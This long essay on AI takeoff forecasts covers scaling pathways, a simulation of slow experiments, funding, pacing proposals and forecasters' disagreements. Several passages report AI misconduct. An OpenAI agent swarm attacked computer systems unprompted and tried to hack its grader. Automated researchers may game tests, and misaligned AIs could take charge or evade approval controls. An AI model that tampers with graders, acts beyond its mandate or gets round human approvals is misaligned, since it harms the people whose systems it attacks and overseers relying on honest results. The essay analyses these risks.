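Reed's argument works well against the idea that an AI could leave the data center already expert at everything, but less well against the idea that it could learn very quickly once it is out. Reed replies that developers can't tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems to test on. That seems too pessimistic, because they can use problems the AI has never seen. Besides unfamiliar video games, Patel suggests training an AI only on texts from before 1700 and timing how long it takes to work out general relativity. Developers would learn little about an AI's charm or political judgment from such tests, but they could measure how fast it learns.

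AI companies are also connected to the wider economy through their models, which already work for many businesses. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that 30 to 50 percent of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users. The models currently learn little from this work, but if they could learn from it, widespread use would become a source of the data that Reed says is missing. Reed also expects superintelligence to come this way, but slowly and at great expense.

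How quickly AI can learn from experience depends on the field. Suppose an AI needs as much experience to become an excellent salesperson as a person does, about ten years. A thousand copies that shared everything they learned could collect that much in less than four days. But if the skill is choosing which products to develop, and a product takes three years to succeed or fail, a thousand copies could try a thousand products, at enormous cost, and still wait three years for the first results. AI should therefore improve much faster at selling, customer service and routine negotiation than at long-term strategy, even if it learns equally well from experience in all of them.

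Experience goes out of date when opponents adapt. A sales technique stops working when buyers learn to recognize it, and a military tactic when the enemy finds an answer. Reed, for example, spends weeks planning for each game of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of war and diplomacy, and the plan bears almost no relation to what happens after the first five minutes. An AI would have the same trouble with a plan it had made in isolation. But people also take time to adapt, so an AI that adapted faster would gain from a changing situation. It would lose that advantage against opponents who had similar AI. Genewein and colleagues expect this in computer security, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it.

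### Four routes to superintelligence

AI could also become superhuman in the wider world without automating AI research first. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, which may all happen at once. Only one is recursive improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The other three are scaling up existing methods, finding a new paradigm, and combining many AIs into a collective that can do what no single AI can.

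Scaling is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in ten years. Companies could use the increase to do larger training runs, let models think longer about each problem, or run more copies.

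Even if AI gained no new abilities, the same work would get much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending doesn't grow. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. A small business could then afford work that only the richest AI companies can pay for now. The researchers call this cognitive industrialization, by analogy with what machines did to manual work.

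Easy copying also makes AI collectives practical. Second Thoughts points out that a human team often has to wait for the one member who understands some part of the project, while a team of AIs can copy that member. A new paradigm is the hardest pathway to forecast. O'Neill worried in the September debate that progress might need a fundamentally new technology that existing AI can't invent.

Genewein and colleagues also list reasons why these pathways might be slow. Capabilities might rise by only a constant amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so exponential growth in compute would produce steady progress without acceleration. Investors may not keep increasing their spending 2.5-fold every year. More capable models may need enough extra computing to cancel out the savings. Good training data could run out, though models might replace it with data from their own attempts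 at tasks, in simulations or in the real world. Work that still needs people would hold up the rest, though the delay would also give companies a strong reason to automate that work.

Several of these frictions affect recursive improvement as well as scaling, so the four pathways' chances of success are not independent. A shortage of data about how people run businesses would be a problem for all of them. Genewein and colleagues also say that legal limits and the ways AI can interact with the world will matter greatly, but leave both out of their analysis. Their conclusion that AI progress might keep accelerating is therefore about what AI will be able to work out, and doesn't cover how quickly it could act on the answers.

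### Waiting for reality

Even an AI with a perfect plan may have to wait for a chemical reaction, a factory or a court. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to ask how much intelligence helps when each experiment takes a fixed amount of time. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer.

In the simulation, an agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and the value of each can depend on which others the agent has already confirmed. The agent can't test some of them until it has confirmed others, just as nobody could have tested relativity before the mathematics existed. Most scenarios also include duds, hypotheses that never lead to an improvement.

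Intelligence is the probability, *β*, that the agent picks the best hypothesis available. The rest of the time it picks at random. Luuk sets *β* at 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses would be productive, the superintelligent agent's speed advantage is:

speed-up = (0.9 + 0.1*r*) / (0.1 + 0.9*r*)

The speed-up is only 1.7 when half the hypotheses are productive, because guessing works well. It rises to 8.3 when one in a hundred is productive, and it cannot exceed 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

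Luuk ran each scenario 100 times. A test takes 1 unit of time in the first four rows of the table and 100 units in the last two.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 70% already known, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Hard: the same, with three duds per real hypothesis | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% known, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
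| Digital, with ten steps that need authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: like digital, but with slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with ten steps that need authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The superintelligent agent takes 12 steps on the easy problem and 13 on the hard one. Its advantage grows from 1.8-fold on the easy problem to 7.5-fold on the hard one because the regular agent wastes so much time on ideas that fail. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeoff through new physical technology, because intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas fail, and in the physical world those problems also need slow experiments.

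The dilemma is real, but the table shows that intelligence can still make a large difference. On the hard problem, it cuts the time from 98 steps to 13. If one unit of time were a day, the superintelligent agent would finish the physical problem in less than three years, while the regular agent would need 24. Three years is far too long for a takeoff that lasts days, which is Luuk's main target, but it is compatible with one that lasts a few years.

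The size of the speed-up also depends directly on the values Luuk chose for *β*, which nobody has measured for human scientists. With a less capable baseline of 0.009, the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital scenario rises to 54-fold. The simulation also leaves out several ways a very capable AI might save time. The agent can't run tests in parallel or use one experiment to learn about many hypotheses. It also can't invent a faster test, which Luuk acknowledges could make later experiments much quicker. The simulation illustrates well why slow tests set a minimum time, but it is poor evidence of how long that minimum is.

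The effect of the authorization steps may carry over better to the wider world. In the digital scenario, they make the regular agent only 1.6 times slower but the superintelligent agent almost five times slower, because it wastes no time on bad ideas and so spends most of its time waiting for permission. Part of the effect is artificial, because the agent puts off the slow steps until the end, while a sensible planner would apply for permission early and work on something else in the meantime.

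### Bringing a new drug to patients

Developing a new drug is a useful example because it involves thinking, laboratory work, human biology and a government agency. According to Luuk, making a molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. The table's round numbers are guesses that fit those ranges, meant only to show which steps an AI could shorten.

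| Step | Now | With superhuman AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a molecule | 24 months | 1 month | Very little |
| Make and test versions in the laboratory | 18 months | 6 months | Chemistry and growing cells, though fewer rounds |
| Test for toxicity | 6 months | 4 months | Harm that appears slowly |
| Run clinical trials | 72 months | 48 months | Recruiting patients and watching the disease |
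| Get approval | 12 months | 9 months | The agency's own review |
| Total | 132 months | 68 months | |

The AI does the first step 24 times as fast, but the patient gets the drug only about twice as soon. Doing that step instantly would save only one more month. During the trials, the AI can find suitable patients, choose better measurements and analyze the results overnight, but a disease that develops over two years still won't show its course in a week.

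Better judgment may matter more than speed. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials now succeeds, and a superhuman AI raises that to one in two. A company that tested the same number of candidates would then get five times as many new drugs, although the first would still take more than five years.

Some of the waiting is also a choice. In 2020, regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, partly because companies overlapped steps they normally do one after another. A government that trusted AI's predictions, or badly wanted a treatment, could shorten the waits in the last two rows of the table. An AI that was good at persuading officials might help bring that about.

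AI could make some weapon countermeasures much faster to develop, but those that need new hardware may take just as long as before. If an army can defeat a new enemy drone by changing the software in its jammers, an AI could write the change in an hour and soldiers could install it the same day. If the army needs a new interceptor, it has to build prototypes, test them and find a factory. It also needs to know what works at the front, and Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. No software fix would last long, because the enemy will change its drone in response, but a side that could produce a new fix every day would have an advantage over one that needed a month.

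Human competitors also have to wait for trials and factories, so physical delays don't stop an AI from being decisively better than people at steering outcomes. The delays do limit how far ahead it can get in a given time, and they might keep its superiority from being obvious for several years.

### What an AI could do quickly

Some kinds of steering involve almost no physical waiting. Luuk gives the examples of exploiting software flaws, breaking into networks and manipulating financial systems, where an agent can try something, see the result and try again within seconds. Trading, online fraud, contract drafting and most planning also involve almost no physical waiting. AI already does related work quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, and an AI that translated a 500,000-line program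 into a different programming language in less than two weeks.

Persuasion, sales and negotiation take longer because the other person has to read, think and reply. Second Thoughts gives the example of a customer support agent, who can only talk as fast as the customer does. An AI can hold a million conversations at once, so it could change many minds in a day if people were willing to talk to it, but it would still have to wait until a careful buyer was ready to sign.

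Digital action can also have physical results. An AI with money can hire people, order parts and pay for laboratory time, and an AI that controls a power station's computers can cause a blackout without building anything. How long such actions take depends mainly on who has to approve them. Luuk recommends requiring several people to approve critical actions, or using physical keys, so that deceiving one employee isn't enough. These measures would slow down even a very capable AI, unless it found a way around them before anyone noticed. But every approval also slows down the company that uses the AI, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to make companies gradually drop these requirements.

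## What could delay the transition

The transition could take longer than most short-timeline forecasts predict, because they assume that AI companies develop the technology as fast as they can. Chips, electricity or money could run short, governments or the companies themselves could slow the work down, and AI systems doing research could cheat and produce many false results. Some of these problems would delay the automation of AI research, while others would slow takeoff after it had begun.

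### Money

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The combined total of up to $740 billion is 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025. Genewein and colleagues assumed that spending on AI hardware would grow faster, 2.5-fold a year. The two growth rates aren't strictly comparable, since a company can move money from warehouses to AI chips without raising its total. Either way, 2.5-fold growth couldn't last long, because it would take spending from $740 billion in 2026 to $11.6 trillion in 2029, around a tenth of world output.

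The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in October 2026. They spend more cash, including on buildings and equipment, than they bring in, so they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Investors seem willing to fund AI companies for now. Anthropic's stock market debut in November broke records, although its shares later fell below the offer price for a time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

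Investors will eventually want revenue to match. In the interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Businesses may need time to adopt new models, or the latest gains may be in work that few customers pay for, such as research mathematics. Companies may also be using chips for their own research instead of serving customers, in which case slow revenue growth would go along with faster research. The cause matters to lenders because over three years, revenue rises 64-fold if it quadruples annually but eightfold if it doubles annually.

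### How much slower hardware growth would matter

If money or chips ran short, the effect on a forecast would depend on how much of AI progress comes from computing power. Extending METR's trend at four months per doubling gave a work-year time horizon in August 2028, 20 months after December 2026. If horizons grow in step with effective compute, a hardware slowdown that starts now changes the wait to:

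months left = 20 / (1 − *f* × *s*)

Here *s* is the share of progress that comes from more compute, and *f* is the fraction by which compute growth slows. *s* is about 55 percent based on the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, or 20 to 40 percent based on the estimate that 60 to 80 percent of progress comes from algorithms. If compute growth halves (*f* = 0.5), compute grows about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, so one year's usual increase takes two years.

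| Compute's share of progress | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | October 2028 | January 2029 |
| 40% | January 2029 | September 2029 |
| 55% | March 2029 | August 2030 |

These delays are short, from two months to two years, but the table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate. Progress would probably slow, because researchers need chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, halving the growth of experimental compute for a year leaves research about 26 percent slower than it would have been. Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs, though Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers this a small drag on a software-only explosion. If algorithmic progress and compute growth both halved, AI would reach the work-year horizon in April 2030. If algorithmic progress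 halved and compute stopped growing, AI would reach it in 2034, using the 55 percent share.

Opposition to new data centers could also slow hardware growth. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

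A developer blocked by a local ban can look for another site. If opposition and slow grid connections made a third of the new capacity planned for a year open a year late, compute would grow about 2.8-fold that year instead of 3.75-fold. By the same formula, this would delay progress by at most six weeks, and the companies would regain much of that time when the sites opened. Bans would cause longer delays if whole states adopted them, or if suitable sites with enough electricity became hard to find anywhere.

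### Decisions to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He asked for independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

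Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Others doubt that the companies mean it. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

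Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

A wait like this causes little delay while models improve gradually, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait loses a little over two days of progress, and a 90-day wait loses 15. The wait would matter more during a fast takeoff. If automated researchers could produce a better model every month, a 90-day wait before each model could start on its successor might stretch the cycle to four months.

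Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such close competition is a good reason to think the delay sets Anthropic back, but it also means the delay does little to slow the industry. If Anthropic is two months ahead, even a year's delay there moves the date when AI first reaches a threshold by only two months, because a rival then gets there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example while in the lead encourages its rivals to race as well.

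OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on pretraining loss that every company could adopt. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In the December post on pacing the frontier, Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

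Models with roughly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on pretraining loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into an SAR. If so, the limit might not delay an SAR much.

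Companies could also game the measure. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Another problem is that, while the limit holds, researchers can keep finding better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use in larger training runs. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If a company later broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, capabilities could jump close to where they would have been without it. Thieves could also take the unused methods and get ahead. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time now and companies could add other limits later.

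Christiano says AI companies should stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft, which would take at least months and possibly six to twelve, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. If algorithmic improvements account for 60 to 80 percent of progress and hardware kept growing, a six-month stop would delay progress by about four or five months, and a twelve-month stop by seven to ten. Few unused software improvements would build up during the stop unless someone broke the agreement.

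Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. The two companies might still need the government's help. Amodei notes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law would apply to every AI company in the United States. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress had passed it on the day the article appeared, those measures would have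 started in June 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects an SAR.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could delay AI's effects on the wider world. But companies already use unreleased models for research, so requiring approval at release might barely slow that research. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

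The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development altogether. It has not become law either. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), supports legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable."

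### AI researchers that cheat

Untrustworthy AI may also slow AI development. This possibility came up in Kokotajlo's conversation with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. An AI rewarded for better scores can get them by improving the model it is working on or by tampering with the test. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. If automated researchers did the same, a company could waste weeks of computing power following up false results.

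If AI cheated on research tasks, people would have to check more of its work, and checking limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does a task in a tenth of the time a person would take, and a person spends a quarter of the original time checking the result. The task then gets done almost three times as fast as before. If cheating makes the check take half the original time, the speed-up falls to 1.7 times. Making the AI ten times faster would then raise the speed-up only to about 2 times.

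But this kind of cheating costs the company money, so the company has a strong reason to fix it. For the next few generations of models, Christiano expects help from better graders and from fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Other AIs could also do some of the checking, provided they didn't cheat too.

Misalignment slows research only when it makes the research worse. An AI with its own goals might do excellent, honest work for years because better AI would serve those goals, and nobody would slow down over a problem they hadn't noticed. Kokotajlo doesn't count on misalignment to delay the transition. He thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

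Misalignment could cause a longer delay by frightening people. The OpenAI incident did little economic damage, but it was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. After a worse incident, governments might adopt within weeks measures that they have so far only discussed.

### A later start or a longer takeoff

Delaying the start of takeoff may delay its end by much less. Suppose that once AI has automated its own research, progress is proportional to the number of chips, and superintelligence follows two years later. If the automation happens a year late while the stock of chips keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, takeoff begins with 3.75 times as many chips and lasts about 14 months. Superintelligence then arrives less than two months later, and people have about ten months less to deal with what happens during takeoff.

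This example exaggerates the effect because it leaves out the software feedback loop and assumes that progress depends only on chips. But it supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that a late takeoff could be very fast. A shortage of chips or money would avoid this problem, because less hardware would be waiting to be used, and it could both delay the start of takeoff and make it longer. Mandatory human checks and waiting periods between models mostly make takeoff longer, since they take up a larger share of the time as research speeds up.

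Slowing the takeoff might help more than delaying its start. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because people could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano worries that a company in the middle of takeoff would have a lot to lose by stopping, because an adversary could steal its models and carry on, so he wants the pause now, while the companies fix their security.

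## Where forecasters disagree and why

People who have read the same reports about AI research still give dates more than a decade apart. In their November 2026 conversation, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a lot, including that the world needs a serious plan for very powerful AI. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at 10 to 20 percent.

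### Dates side by side

Those two forecasts are easy to compare because, unlike most forecasts, they share a threshold and a deadline. Paul Christiano told Patel that superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. This may agree closely with Kokotajlo's forecast, although it sounds more cautious because it covers a much shorter period. If the chance stayed at one in three for each further year, the cumulative chance would reach nearly 60 percent by the end of 2028.

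Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, but if there is no slowdown, would be surprised if nobody had come close to one by the end of 2028. Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely but doesn't give a probability.

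Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In July 2026 his median date for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80 percent range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science.

Other researchers think existing methods can't produce AI that steers real-world outcomes better than humans do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe two of the best known. Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award, argues that systems trained to predict the next word lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He proposes a different design that would learn by observing. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade",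 and possibly much longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning can go much further without radical changes.

Forecasters who think AI needs a new paradigm may still predict a relatively early date. LeCun's decade would end in 2034, before Ord's median and before Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a much shorter timeline, predicting in January 2026 that AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

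| Forecaster | Date given | Threshold | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 | None stated |
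| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | A little under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | None stated |
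| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | None stated |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-laureate level in several fields | Within one to two years | None stated |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer | A new kind of design |

### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Several of these forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down. In December 2026, a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, estimated a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by a year or more, as Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The estimate covers both government orders and voluntary decisions by companies. Oscar calculates that adding the panel's answers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts moves the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation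 treats a slowdown as equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten, which is doubtful because governments need time to act.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This doesn't show that they expect superintelligence soon, since even a small chance of catastrophe may be reason enough to slow down.

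*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in October, compared the expectations of the company's staff with those of the American public. It found that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030.

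Part of the gap probably comes from experience. On tasks that suit AI, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. The staff also see new models first, and people who expect AI to be important are more likely to take a job at Anthropic. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The staff and the public therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the effects of those abilities.

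On Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven. Sarma and colleagues warn that the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than most, because the site needs a test that someone can eventually check. Real-money prediction markets have another weakness. Few traders bet on long-range questions because they would have to tie up their money for years, and a rich trader can move the price.

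AI forecasters may eventually do better than any of these groups. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as Claude are about six months behind. Nobody yet knows how well this skill extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When TED-AI will arrive if nobody slows down is also a conditional question, and it is harder because nothing like TED-AI's arrival has happened before.

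The older surveys are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. The 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents gave median dates of 2047 for machines beating people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. A year of progress in AI, which included the release of ChatGPT, brought the first date forward by 13 years, much less than the 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions in 2023.

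### How earlier predictions fared

Over about the past 18 months, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026) compares predictions with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many of the predictions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) about AI.

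| What people predicted | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
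| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd's predictions for two test scores were more optimistic than most people's, but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers thought extreme, projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

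The experts also disagreed greatly with one another. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. AI solved one the following year. The forecasters who expected slower progress did worse on this question, losing 1.7 points under the logarithmic rule compared with 0.3 for the other group, though this is only one question.

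Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. The first was often picking a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because in early 2025 it was not clear whether the faster trend would last. The second was thinking about test scores in percentage points. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2 to 4 percent can raise a score of 10 percent to 20 percent, not 12.

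Those mistakes alone don't justify moving every date earlier again, because the November 2026 forecasts already use the faster trend, and some assume further acceleration. The people with the shortest timelines have also made mistakes in the other direction. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic. Events they expected within six months took six to 18. If Amodei's forecast of one to two years stretched in the same proportion, AI would reach Nobel level in one to six years, between 2027 and early 2032.

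In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of the five bold predictions settled by September came true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

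Five predictions are far too few to calculate a success rate, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. But they fit a pattern in Todd's results. AI beat forecasts most clearly on tests with checkable answers. Predictions that AI would take over people's work were more often too early, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Revenue is a partial exception, because it grew faster than superforecasters expected, though Todd's own revenue guess of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

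### Three questions behind each date

A forecast of superhuman AI that comes from automated research depends on three questions. Will AI automate AI research in time? If so, will progress compound, with each improvement speeding up the next? And if it does, will the resulting AI become superhuman in other fields as well? The chance that all three answers are yes is:

chance = P(automated in time) × P(compounds, if automated) × P(spreads, if it compounds)

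The next table gives two sets of answers. They are illustrative numbers, not anyone's published estimates.

| Question | Shorter timelines | Longer timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI research automated in time? | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Does progress then compound? | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Does it spread to other fields? | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| All three | 54% | 17% |

The results are close to what Kokotajlo and Erdil gave for the period before 2029. The two forecasters in the table don't disagree wildly on any question. Both think AI will probably automate AI research and that its abilities would then probably spread. Most of the gap between their totals comes from the second question. If the second forecaster changed only that answer to the first forecaster's 0.8, the second forecaster's total would double to 34 percent. Matching the first forecaster on only the first question would give 22 percent, and on only the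 third, 20 percent.

Erdil attributes most of the disagreement to the second question. He told Patel that the evidence isn't good enough to be confident that better AI would keep making better use of a fixed supply of chips and data for long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. He still expects AI to improve quickly. By the end of 2027, he expects it to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

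Ord's main doubts are also about compounding, though he has some about the first link too. LeCun and Marcus doubt the first link more deeply. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of this view, in which existing AI can neither reach human level nor invent the design that would. In that case, faster coding and more experiments would only improve a method that can't succeed. Mowshowitz doubts the first link much less, questioning only whether an SAR will arrive as early as 2027. Once it exists, he expects TED-AI or something stronger to follow quickly.

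Tadepalli raises the third question more tentatively than Reed. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will hold AI back, but admits to not having thought about it nearly enough. The more developed objection concerns the first link, whether AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

Kokotajlo, Patel and Christiano give fairly high answers to all three questions. But a forecaster can consider each step likely and still expect at least one not to happen by the deadline. Giving each step a 70 percent chance, for example, yields about one in three overall, which is Christiano's figure for a single year.

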